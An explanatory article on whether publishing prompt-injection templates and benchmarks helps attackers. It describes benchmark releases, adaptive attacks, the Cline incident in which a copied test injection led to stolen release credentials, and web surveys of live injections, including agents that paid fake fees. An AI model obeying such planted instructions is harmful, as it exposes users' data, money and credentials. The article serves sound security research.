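# Dual-use risks of publishing prompt-injection attack templates and benchmark cases

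## What prompt-injection templates and benchmark cases are

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. An attacker can type this text directly into a chat window. Most current research concerns indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants the text in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a file. The victim may only have asked for a summary. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the independent researcher Simon Willison proposed the name in September 2022, and Kai Greshake and five co-authors described the indirect form in February 2023.

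Researchers test how well models resist prompt injection by building benchmarks, which are collections of ready-made attacks, with tasks and scoring rules, that anyone can run against a new model or defence. They usually publish these benchmarks so that other people can check the results and compare their own. This makes the benchmarks dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes, because an attacker can use the same text as a developer to find where an assistant fails.

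### Why data can act as an instruction

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters a database command into a field meant for ordinary data. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database engine never runs the data. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no such separation. The developer's rules, the user's request and the retrieved page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model predicts the next one. In his example, a recruiter uses a system that scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The line may work, because the model receives it in the same form as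 the recruiter's own request.

Model makers mark each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and train the model to rank these sources. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model's internal activations reflect these labels. They trained simple classifiers on the activations for identical web text under different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. The classifiers then assigned injected text to the role whose style it imitated, whatever its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers found the least role confusion and 70% where they found the most. This is a correlation, but a fairly informative one, because the researchers measured the confusion before the model had written anything.

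Better labelling helps but does not fully prevent prompt injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters and role labels as useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same internal space with no enforced separation. The theorem does not limit how rare failures could become in those models.

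The harm a prompt injection can cause depends on what the model is able to do. A model that only writes text will, at worst, write something wrong or embarrassing. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it send mail, run commands or buy things. David C advises assuming that an attacker who gets through has direct access to those tools. Rijo cites EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where a single crafted email could make the assistant leak data without the user clicking on anything.

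### One benchmark case, taken apart

A benchmark case is one complete test. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about repairing bicycles, and a tester has planted a sentence in the page asking any assistant that summarises it to include the word "heron". The word is harmless and would be unlikely to appear in the summary otherwise, so its presence is a good sign that the model followed the planted instruction.

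| Part | What it is | In the heron case |
|---|---|---|
| User's task | The legitimate request | Summarise the bicycle page |
| Carrier | The document, page, message or tool output that holds the payload | The bicycle page |
| Attack template | A reusable pattern of injected text with blanks for details such as the target, the tool and the goal | A request to the assistant to put [word] into [output] |
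| Payload | The template with its blanks filled in, ready to be placed before a model | The same request, with "heron" and "the summary" in the blanks |
| Tools | What the model can do during the test | A page reader, and a mock tool for saving the summary |
| Scoring rule | The test of whether the attack worked | The saved summary uses "heron" as the planted sentence asked |

A mock tool is a stand-in for a real one: it records or simulates an action and has no effect outside the test.

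Harmless goals like this one are useful for testing whether an agent follows injected instructions. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built 100 scenarios around such goals. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the injected text is meant to make the agent log health readings instead. They reason that a model may refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft, yet still follow other instructions from a web page. A harmless goal isolates that weakness. They add that a series of innocent-looking steps can amount to a harmful one, so a technique tested with a harmless goal can still be dangerous.

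The distinction between template and payload matters most to anyone deciding what to publish. The heron case is innocent only because of what fills its blanks. Someone could fill them differently without changing the surrounding pattern that persuades the assistant to comply.

A plain search for "heron" is not a reliable way to score an attack. The word belongs on a page about wetlands, and a careful assistant might use it when warning its user about a planted request to mention herons. The first problem calls for a clean copy of the page, and *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supplies one for every attacked page in its benchmark, identical except for the injection. For the second, the scorer has to look at what the agent did. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in StakeBench, a benchmark of attacks on shopping agents in which mentioning or discussing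 the injected text never counts as success. StakeBench applies the rule strictly. In one case, the planted text is meant to make the agent place three separate orders, and a single order for three units scores as a failed attack.

### What a release contains

StakeBench, which dates from June 2026, stores each template as a structured record with nine fields:

- an identifier
- the party that bears the harm (user, seller or platform)
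- the harmful objective
- the channel, direct or indirect
- the surface that carries the text, such as a product review
- the blanks to fill
- the user's innocent task, for indirect attacks only
- the attack itself, with the injected content, its location and the attacker's goal
- a pointer to the scoring instructions

There are 22 such templates, which Wang and colleagues filtered for realism and other criteria. Filling in each one for 12 product categories gives 264 cases. The paper prints its sample payloads only in paraphrase, but the public repository contains the full text, the finished cases and the scoring prompts. The release is therefore less guarded than it appears from the paper alone.

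*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) contains 40 benign tasks and 56 attack scenarios for agents that work through a computer's command line. Each task is a folder with the user's instruction, the starting files, a recipe for building the environment, a list of places where an attack could go, and a script that checks whether the agent finished the job. Each attack has a payload template, the kinds of place it fits, its position within that place, and checkable signs of success. The attacks fall into five groups: 11 steal data, 13 alter data without permission, 12 gain privileges, 10 corrupt the system or disable its safeguards, and 10 tamper with the software it installs.

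The INFUSE release also includes the code that runs everything and logs of the agents' runs, with the scorers' verdicts. The licences let anyone reuse and alter the material with attribution. Each log record lists the model, the task, the attack and any defence in place. Someone could sort the records to find which attacks worked best against a particular model, which they couldn't learn from the templates alone.

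### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the model does what the payload asks:

attack success rate = successful runs ÷ all runs

StakeBench has 13 indirect prompt-injection templates. Wang and colleagues ran each one three times in each of 12 product categories, for a total of 468 runs per pairing of agent and model. The browser agent NanoBrowser, running on GPT-5, followed the payload's instructions in 195 of those runs (41.67%). The highest rate among the four pairings was 68.59% (321 runs).

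An average like this can hide differences between templates that a publisher needs to know about. The 41.67% figure includes one template that biases a product assessment and worked in all 36 of its runs, and four others that never worked. One of those four, which tries to change a delivery address, succeeded in 30 of 36 runs when Gemini-2.5-Flash replaced GPT-5 in the same agent. A template's success rate therefore depends on the model and agent it is tested with, and a template that never works in one setup may be among the most effective in another.

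The reported success rate also depends on the scoring method, so it is not exact. Nguyen and colleagues scored INFUSE in two ways. The average success rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the logs and 15.4% when scripts looked for concrete traces, such as a changed file. When the researchers inspected 50 of the disagreements, they most often found that the agent had started on the attacker's goal without leaving the expected trace. The language model also missed 24 of 60 runs in which human annotators found that the agent had complied. That sample deliberately included many difficult runs, so the miss rate may not hold for the whole benchmark.

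### Fixed templates and adaptive attacks

All the rates so far come from fixed templates, which testers use unchanged against every model and defence. An adaptive attack is one the attacker revises in response to the target's behaviour. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, similarly distinguishes a fixed attacker, who chooses the text independently of the defended model, from an adaptive attacker, who queries that model repeatedly and tunes the text to it.

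Injections can succeed far more often when they are revised against a target than when they are replayed as written. Chen and colleagues built an adaptive attacker that tries an injection from their own benchmark on a sandboxed agent, then repeatedly rewrites it based on how it failed, until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. Attacks that worked on only a few percent of tasks as written reached success rates of up to 95.41% after revision, and 78.79% on average across the agents tested. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Adaptive attacks had success rates of up to 50.0% against several defences that held up well against fixed attacks.

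Newer fixed templates still succeed against agents with more freedom to act. StakeBench's fixed templates succeeded in at least 41.67% of runs with every agent tested, including two that ran on GPT-5. In INFUSE, success rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, with GPT-5.4 at 12.6%. Kurakin and colleagues write that by mid-2025 fixed templates no longer succeeded against the frontier models of the time, which seems right for the early benchmarks they discuss but too strong as a general rule. A low success rate does not show that a template is safe to publish, because an adaptive attacker can use the published text as a first draft.

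### Harm during the test and harm after publication

Testing and publishing this material carry two separate risks. During a test, the agent may do real harm by sending a real email, buying a real product or leaking a real password. Later, people may use the published text to attack someone. Either harm can occur without the other. Trying an unpublished payload on a live shop risks only the first, while a researcher who runs a data-stealing payload entirely on mock tools and then posts it online avoids the first but may contribute to the second.

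Ethics statements often conflate the risk of running the experiments with the risk of publishing the attacks. Wang and colleagues argue that releasing StakeBench gives an attacker little extra help, because its attacks need no more access than an ordinary reviewer has and follow patterns already in the literature. That claim is about publication, and it can be tested. But to limit the remaining risk, they point to their sandbox, which contained no real users or payment details. The sandbox protected people during the experiments but does nothing to prevent misuse of the repository after release. Nguyen and colleagues are more careful. They concede that someone could adapt INFUSE's payloads for misuse, and they present their isolation measures as limits on harm during evaluation. Their only reassurance about the release is that the package contains static templates and no trained model for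 generating attacks.

Some publication rules already separate the effects of doing research from the effects of publishing it. USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, requires authors to identify who may be affected by the research process and who by the publication of its results, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). Under the 2026 wording, as given in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, authors must consider the effects of publication "now and in the future". The code of ethics at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, fits prompt-injection templates less well. It calls for safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, but a library of templates is not a model. It also calls for authors who expose a security flaw to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner, but the weakness that the templates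 exploit exists in many systems with different owners.

The two dangers also affect a publication decision differently. The relevant measure is the added risk, which is the expected harm with publication minus the expected harm without it. Researchers have finished their own tests by the time they decide what to release, so any damage from those tests is the same either way and doesn't add to the risk of publishing. The added risk comes from what other people do with the material. Most of that harm would be deliberate misuse, but it also includes accidents, as when someone downloads a benchmark in good faith and runs it against a real mailbox.

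## Working out how a template could be turned into a real attack

Publishing an attack template could be risky because it saves attackers the work of finding wording that makes an assistant obey an instruction. Anyone who downloads the template can fill in its blanks with a more harmful goal. This worry is reasonable, but wording is only one part of a real attack, and published material varies widely in how many of the other parts it includes.

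### What an attacker needs

Suppose a thief wants to use a published template against companies whose AI assistants read incoming invoices. The thief has to find such a company and get an invoice into an inbox that its assistant reads. The wording has to work on that assistant, which may run on a different model from the one in the published tests, behind defences the thief can't see. The assistant also needs tools that can carry out the thief's goal, since one that can only file documents can't make a payment. Finally, the thief needs a way to profit, such as an account to receive the money and enough time to empty it before anyone notices.

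A generic template provides little of what an attacker needs to carry out a real attack. A complete benchmark case provides more, and a proof of concept, which shows that a specific flaw in a named product can be exploited, can provide nearly all of it.

| What the attacker needs | Generic template | Complete benchmark case | Proof of concept against a named product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target within reach | No | No, the target is simulated | Yes, until someone fixes the flaw |
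| A way to place text before it | No | An example of a carrier and a position within it | Yes, the actual route |
| Wording that works | A first draft | A draft, sometimes with results for particular models | Yes, tried on the product or a copy of it |
| A goal its tools can carry out | No, the goal is blank | Yes, for the mock tools | Yes |
| A way to profit | No | No | Often a strong hint, since it shows what access the attack gives |

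A benchmark case reveals more than a bare template because it shows how the parts fit together. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that help run computer networks, is a typical example. Each record in its release is to contain the task, the type and text of the document the agent reads, the available tools, the trusted policy settings and the labels for scoring. The scenario files also separate weak attacks from strong ones. According to the paper's ethics section, the tools are mock tools and the benchmark provides no means of attacking live network equipment. But anyone can copy the text out of a record and place it where an agent with real tools may read it.

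Copied text will often fail because an injection's effect depends on its context, and an attacker who has only the template doesn't know the target's context. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a request to send a finished report to a certain address. An agent asked to summarise the document should treat the request as part of the text to summarise, but an agent told to do whatever the document says should send the report. The source matters too, since a system may trust an email from a colleague but distrust the same words from a stranger.

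*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), which presents a benchmark of attacks that tamper with the user's own task, makes a similar point in its defence. It acknowledges in its ethics statement that the work could in principle help an attacker write injections, but gives two reasons why the risk is limited. One is that the attacks are passive, because the attacker plants the text but cannot control whether or when an agent reads it. That describes a web page well but fits an inbox or a support queue poorly, since an agent may read every message there as soon as it arrives.

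Each benchmark case is written for the tools, records and decisions of one simulated environment, so an attacker would have to redesign it to attack a real system. The protection this gives depends on how much work the redesign takes.

### How hard it is to fit an attack to a new target

Some of this work is now automated. Chang and colleagues built a generator that makes variants of an existing benchmark case by changing chosen properties, such as whether the injection relates to the topic of the user's request. They applied it to 40 cases from AgentDojo, an established benchmark of simulated tools, and some of the variants succeeded where the originals had not. They built the generator to find gaps in defensive testing, but it also shows that software can do a good part of the adapting, at least when it has a full description of the user's task and the system.

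*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on reuse. It tests agents that operate a whole computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In each test, a language model writes an injection, and the system posts it as a comment on a forum that the agent reads while doing a job for its user. Scripts then inspect the computer, and the attack counts as successful only if the agent both did what the attacker wanted and finished the user's job.

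When an attack fails, the attacking system analyzes the record of the run, identifies what seems to have blocked it, and writes a "principle" for getting past that obstacle. A principle is plain-language advice on how to construct an injection, and is more abstract than a template. The system saves it in a library for later tasks.

The benchmark's fixed template succeeded in 16% of 50 cases against Claude Opus 4.6, 4% against Claude Opus 4.8 and none against Gemini 3.5 Flash. With up to ten attempts per case and the growing library, SIR reached 54%, 24% and 28% respectively. The SIR results apply to an attacker who can watch the target and learn from it, which reading the paper alone doesn't allow.

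The more useful experiment for a publication decision is the one in which Xiong and colleagues froze the library and tried it, with no further feedback, on 50 new cases built around a job the system had never seen. With the frozen library instead of only the original hand-written principles, the same attacker's success rate rose from 28% to 48% on Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% on Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% on Gemini. Principles also carried over between models. One learned solely from failures against Opus 4.6 raised success on Gemini from 8% to 18%, although with 50 cases that means nine successes instead of four.

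So a stranger who obtained the library could skip the discovery stage, which cost the researchers roughly $150 to $250 per round for the Claude models, and keep a good part of the benefit. The experiment somewhat overstates how well the stranger would do, because the attacking model had access to the user's request and the agent was certain to read the planted comment. Outside a benchmark, an attacker has to guess what the user asked for and find a way to get the agent to read the comment.

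Xiong and colleagues write that automated injection and reusable principles could make malicious attacks easier to develop, and that publishing principles and examples may help adversaries even when the purpose is defensive. They add that confining the experiments to a benchmark does not remove these dangers.

Their precautions are weaker than their warning. They encourage people to use the method only in controlled, authorised testing and to report findings about specific products to the developers. But the paper's appendices list a sample of the discovered principles and show three of the injections that worked, and a request for responsible use can't stop a reader from misusing them.

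### The Cline incident

All of this evidence comes from experiments. The best-documented case of someone apparently copying a researcher's injection to use on a real target involves Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant with millions of installations.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort incoming reports on GitHub, where they host their code. The agent read each report as it came in and could run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report and so give the agent text to read. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes how an attacker could start with such a report and eventually obtain the credentials Cline used to publish new versions of its software.

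Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, by email and direct message to Cline's chief executive, but received only a ticket number. Meanwhile, he tested the injection on a mirror, a copy of the project under his own account. Claude followed the injected instructions in every attempt.

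The mirror was public. On 28 January (the evening of 27 January on the US east coast), an unknown account filed a report on the real Cline project containing text very close to Khan's. The account closed the report about five minutes later and retitled it "user error". Khan, who had been checking Cline's automated systems for signs of an attack, noticed suspicious failures in its nightly release process between 31 January and 3 February.

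Khan published his findings on 9 February. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working credentials for publishing Cline's software. Khan passed this on, and Cline answered that it had replaced everything. But staff had deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which developers install Cline's command-line version, and the exposed token still worked.

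On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version. It stayed up for about eight hours, and The Hacker News (2026) cites a count of roughly 4,000 downloads. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that the users had not asked for. Cline found no malicious code and no sign that anyone had taken user data. The harm was small because whoever held the token chose to add a legitimate program, when the same access would have allowed them to ship malware.

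### The evidence for copying

The 28 January report predates Khan's article by 12 days, so the article cannot have been the source. Michael Bargury, who investigated the incident with an AI tool called Raptor, recovered the deleted report from an archive of GitHub activity. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), he argues that the attacker found Khan's mirror instead. Khan confirmed to him that the mirror had been public "until recently", and test reports containing injections had been visible there since 2 January. The unknown account began trying similar techniques on 26 January.

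The similar wording is the best evidence that the attacker drew on Khan's test. Bargury's first note, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, calls the attacker's text "exactly the payload" from that test. This slightly overstates the match, because the attacker's version pointed to the attacker's own code. But both texts used the same invented name for a piece of software, and the name also appears in the test log that Khan published. Two people might independently find the same flaw and even phrase an injection in much the same way, but it is hard to believe that they would also make up the same name.

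Bargury's confidence seems a little high. His finished report expresses high confidence that the actor discovered Khan's public test and then published the unauthorised version. A draft preserved in the log of the investigation, *Claude Code transcript* (2026), gives "medium" confidence that the actor found the test through the mirror, based on circumstantial evidence, and "low" confidence that the same actor published the release, with no direct evidence. An earlier version even named Khan as the suspected owner of the attacking account, until he denied it. The copying is well supported, and the link from the copied text to the release three weeks later is plausible, but someone else could have obtained the token.

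Khan was more careful about how the attacker got in. In his article, he called the route "unclear", though he thought the report-sorting agent was the most obvious one. He wrote this before Bargury recovered the deleted report, so their accounts conflict less than they appear to. After the release, Khan added that whoever published it was presumably the actor who had exploited the same flaw.

Khan's stronger point is that the techniques and tools for the attack were already public. Aikido Security had described the same kind of misconfiguration, and Khan himself had released an open-source tool that automates a later stage. He suspected that the attacker had used it, because the failed nightly runs showed its characteristic trace. Someone with that knowledge could have found Cline's flaw and written their own injection. The mirror evidently saved the attacker some work, but the risk it added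 depends on whether the attack would have happened anyway, and nobody has shown that it would not have.

Bargury thinks the actor was probably a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws for payment or credit. He notes that the addition was harmless and the rest of the software was untouched. He also found that the account had targeted a test project belonging to the software company New Relic a day before it attacked Cline, and he describes that project as an invitation to bug hunters.

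The New Relic connection is weak evidence of good intentions, because people with quite different intentions were evidently trying to exploit the same project. Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* (2026) identifies three accounts that tried to do so on 27 January. The Cline attacker's account is not among them. One of the three, MegaGame10418, took part a month later in activity that Boost Security links to a malicious campaign against several well-known software projects. Boost Security suspects that the account had been using the New Relic project for practice.

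The harmless addition is a better argument, and Bargury may well be right. But the attacker's account name was one letter away from "github-actions", and putting unrequested software on strangers' machines goes well beyond demonstrating a flaw. For a researcher deciding what to make public, the motive matters less than it might seem, because Khan had no say in who found his test, and the next person to find such a test may be less restrained.

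### Why the case proves less about generic templates

Khan's mirror supplied almost everything an attacker needs. It was a copy of the real project, so it identified the target. The test reports showed where to put the text, which wording worked and what the agent could be made to do. The attacker had to add little more than a pointer to their own code. Access to a popular product's release credentials offered obvious ways to profit, and the flaw stayed open for 39 days after Khan reported it. The incident is therefore strong evidence that people will find and use a payload fitted to a live, unfixed target, and may do so within weeks, even if its author never advertised where it was posted.

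Without the project's name, the invented software and the route, Khan's text would only show a way of phrasing a request. That would have been of little use to this attacker. The agent obeyed in every one of Khan's tests, so the difficult part was finding an agent that would read a stranger's text and run commands based on it, not wording the request. A generic template doesn't help an attacker find such an agent.

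Wording matters more when the target resists. In SIR's results, the fixed template barely worked on the newer models, while the discovered principles made a real difference. An attacker who can already reach a well-defended agent might therefore gain more from a published library of principles than the Cline attacker would have gained from a generic template, though the Cline case does not test this possibility.

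Khan's open-source tool is some evidence that general-purpose material can end up in real attacks. If his suspicion is correct, the attacker combined the tool with an injection written for this particular victim. But the tool exploits a feature of GitHub itself, so it works in much the same way on any project with the relevant weakness. A template is less dependable because its success varies with the model and the agent built on it.

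The categories can also overlap. A benchmark case that keeps a real product's name, its actual tools and an attack route that still works is close to a proof of concept. Once the product's maker fixes the flaw, a proof of concept no longer comes with a vulnerable target, and its value to an attacker falls towards that of a template.

The copied text in the Cline case came from a researcher's public test repository, before Khan had published his article. Anyone can read a public repository, so a careful decision about what to include in the eventual paper cannot undo that exposure. The incident does not show an attacker taking text from a benchmark or a research paper. Searches of the live web for published attacks provide more direct evidence about whether that happens.

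## Checking whether published attacks turn up on the live web

If attackers regularly copied injections from papers and benchmarks, some of the copies should appear on public websites. Several teams have searched web archives for injections and found thousands, but most were crude, and many seem to be jokes or complaints about AI companies collecting people's work. No team traced an injection to a particular benchmark, but this offers limited reassurance because none of them set out to do so and their methods were poorly suited to it.

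### Counting injections on public pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Running a machine-learning detector over so many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for set phrases. They gathered phrases typical of prompt injection from attack papers, benchmarks, work on defences, blog posts and public demonstrations, then added variations using synonyms, for a total of 3,963 phrases.

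A page that matches an injection phrase may be a tutorial on the subject, which uses the same words. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the matches by context, and two reviewers kept those that functioned as instructions to a model. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. These were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million, across 285 hosts.

They then added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. They searched those two services directly for the phrases, so only the Common Crawl results indicate how common injections are.

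The researchers sorted the 15,387 injections by wording into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of the cases. Much of this repetition comes from single sites that carry the same text on hundreds of pages, so it doesn't necessarily mean that thousands of people copied from the same few sources. Of the ten templates found on the most pages, four appear on only one host each, and a fifth appears on two.

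Only two of the ten templates spread widely. One tells the model to return random numbers and appears on 373 hosts. The other tells it to repeat a fixed piece of text endlessly and appears on 1,018 hosts, with almost exactly one page per host. That pattern may come from one operator or a shared server set-up rather than from a thousand separate decisions. Neither template much resembles the data theft and tampering that INFUSE tests or the attacks on shoppers in StakeBench.

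### What the injections ask for

| Apparent goal | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the use of personal information or other content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

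The rows add up to more than 15,387 because one injection can have several goals. Khodayari and colleagues class the second and third rows as defensive. Most of the disruptive injections are requests for nonsense, and only 157 contain commands that could delete files or databases. Of the 13 aimed at obtaining data, nine target the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and four target secrets such as access keys. One published example is a request for a copy of the model's prompt data and a limerick about cheese.

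Attacks and defences can be hard to tell apart. The researchers count a request for random numbers as disruption, but one of their examples of data protection combines the same request with a notice about training AI on the site's content. A site owner annoyed by AI crawlers might write either version, so the number of disruptive injections is a poor measure of malice.

Site operators placed about 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl, as messages to whatever AI visits their pages. Another 18% were in material such as job postings, and only 220 injections (1.8%) were in comments and other user contributions. StakeBench and SIR study attacks through user contributions, in which an outsider plants text in a product review or forum comment to hijack someone else's agent.

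### How well they work

To measure the effect of these injections, Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 different ones from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the page containing each. Every model received every page in four formats, from plain text without page structure to the server's complete response. The researchers checked the answers from all 5,200 trials by hand.

The models followed the injection in 81 trials, or about 1.6%. Small models reading plain text complied most often, in 8% of trials. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and between 0.2% and 1.1% for the three formats that kept the page's structure. The researchers think the structure helps models resist the injection because it shows that the injected text is not an ordinary part of the page.

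Some of the low compliance rates overstate the models' robustness, because the formats with the full page code were too long for some models. Models failed to produce a usable answer in 20.3% of trials with the page's HTML and 25.8% of trials with the complete response. A compact snapshot of the page gives a fairer comparison with plain text, since it caused errors in only 3.5% of trials and still reduced compliance to 1.1%. In six trials, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but followed it anyway.

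These rates are far below the 40% or more that StakeBench's fixed templates reached. The figures are not directly comparable, because a model that summarises a page once without tools is a different target from a shopping agent. Still, a gap this large suggests that the injections on live websites are weaker than those researchers publish.

### Looking for researchers' data-theft prompts

A scan by Google provides the most direct evidence on whether attackers reuse published attacks. In *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google researchers Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande describe searching several editions of Common Crawl, each containing two to three billion pages. They first searched for familiar phrases. Because most of the initial matches came from educational pages, they then used Gemini, Google's language model, to classify the intent of the suspicious text, and people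 reviewed the results.

The article reports pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of malicious injections. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The article gives no counts, so the rise could be dozens of cases or thousands.

The researchers did not see "significant amounts of advanced attacks", such as the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. The data-theft case they show is a site owner's experiment. They conclude that attackers had not yet used this research at scale.

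This is decent evidence against widespread copying onto public pages by early 2026, but weaker evidence against occasional copying, because "significant amounts" allows for a few cases. The article also doesn't list the published prompts the researchers meant. The search would have missed any prompt that used none of the starting phrases, so neither Gemini nor a human reviewer would have seen it. Some data-theft attacks aren't written for web pages. EchoLeak, for example, reached its target by email.

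### Signs of criminal use

Security companies' reports contain clearer signs of criminal intent. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes an advertising scam and twelve other cases that its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, detected on live websites. The scam page, which sold "military glasses", carried injections meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Another page promoted a site impersonating a betting company, and others tried to make agents buy running shoes or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which the scam page's technique had worked on a deployed ad reviewer.

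The scam page contained 24 injection attempts, with labels in the code naming the methods. It looks as though the page's author worked through a list of known techniques. That list could just as easily have come from a blog post or a language model as from published research, and Unit 42 did not trace it.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes two further campaigns and tests them on an agent running on 26 models. One campaign used fake documentation for a programming library to tell coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Four models made the payment. The other used a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told models to treat it as the real one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the fake site as real under one set of conditions, but no model did so when it could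 also see the official site.

These tests show that simple injections from the live web can work on some recent models, but not that anyone has lost money. Zscaler ran the payment test in a sandbox and gave the agent no spending limit, to measure the worst case. The cryptocurrency wallet on the fake documentation page had received real payments, but they were larger than the amount specified on the page and may have come from earlier scams. The page also displayed a payment request to human visitors, so even a matching amount wouldn't have shown that an agent had sent it.

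The companies' reports overlap, so adding their cases together would overstate the amount of criminal activity. The running-shoe site is on both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's. The $5,000 page is on Unit 42's list and in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani's April 2026 article for the security company Forcepoint.

Several of Sewani's ten cases don't look like serious attacks. One is a request for a poem about corn if the model can't answer, and another is a request to repeat the word "cows". A third is labeled "AI funnies" in the page's code. Sewani suggests that the label was meant to make the text look harmless to anyone who inspected the code, but it seems more likely that someone at the site thought it was funny.

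A team's data source also affects how malicious the web appears. Unit 42 classed 14.2% of its detections as attempts to destroy data, while the 157 injections with destructive commands make up about 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' collection. The categories don't match exactly, but much of the difference probably comes from how each team found its pages.

### Why familiar wording does not show copying

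Khodayari and colleagues built their search list partly from benchmarks and attack papers, so they were bound to find injections that resembled published ones and miss those that didn't. This limits what we can learn about copying from their figures. For example, they report that 99% of the injections instruct the model to abandon its current task, but many of their search phrases are instructions of that kind. The web could contain many more original injections without changing these figures.

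The researchers acknowledge much of this. They call their count a lower bound and warn that it may miss injections in unfamiliar wording, in other languages or in images. Google's scan has a similar bias, and so does Sewani's, which reports matches for only four phrases.

Two injections can also share wording without either author having seen a benchmark. As Sewani notes, the usual phrases appear in blog posts, product documentation and threat reports, where benchmark authors may also have found them. Sewani nevertheless infers from one case that several attackers are using a shared template or toolkit. The evidence is too weak to support that inference. Khodayari and colleagues found many more examples of repeated wording and say that their data do not show coordination.

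The date an injection was online can rule out some published sources. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of their Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. They found 8,620 copies from about a year earlier, and 5,672 of those (65.8%) already contained an injection. A benchmark published in 2025 or 2026 can't have been the source of text that was online in October 2024. Older benchmarks, including AgentDojo (2024), remain possible sources.

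A later search relied less on known attack phrases. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, looked for any text addressed to AI systems in the headers that servers send with web pages. The search covered 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. Almost all of the 7,959 sites with such text were only pointing AI agents to another resource. Thirty sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those attempts were pranks. Andrews' company, Signals Corps, then read llms.txt files, which site owners use to leave guidance for AI systems, from 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts.

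The phrase lists alone therefore don't explain the low numbers, at least in headers and llms.txt files. But site owners control both, so an outsider's attack on someone else's agent is unlikely to appear in either.

A better test of copying would be to search web archives from before and after a benchmark's release for its most distinctive strings, such as invented company names or oddly worded sentences. An invented name provided the best evidence of copying in the Cline incident. None of these teams reports such a search. This test would catch careless copying but miss an attacker who had a language model reword the text.

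### What web archives miss

Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawling. It therefore lacks most social media, which Google has left for a separate study. It also lacks private email, calendars, shared documents and private code repositories. These gaps matter because an agent that reads someone's inbox may also have access to their files and accounts, which makes it a more valuable target than an AI crawler collecting public pages. A search of web pages could also easily have missed the text used against Cline, since its author posted it in a GitHub report that was later deleted.

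Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) fills part of this gap. The security company watched closed criminal forums, where sellers advertised tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Subscriptions started at around $150 a month. The samples include a meeting invitation meant to make an assistant upload data and a PDF meant to make it send out the user's spreadsheets.

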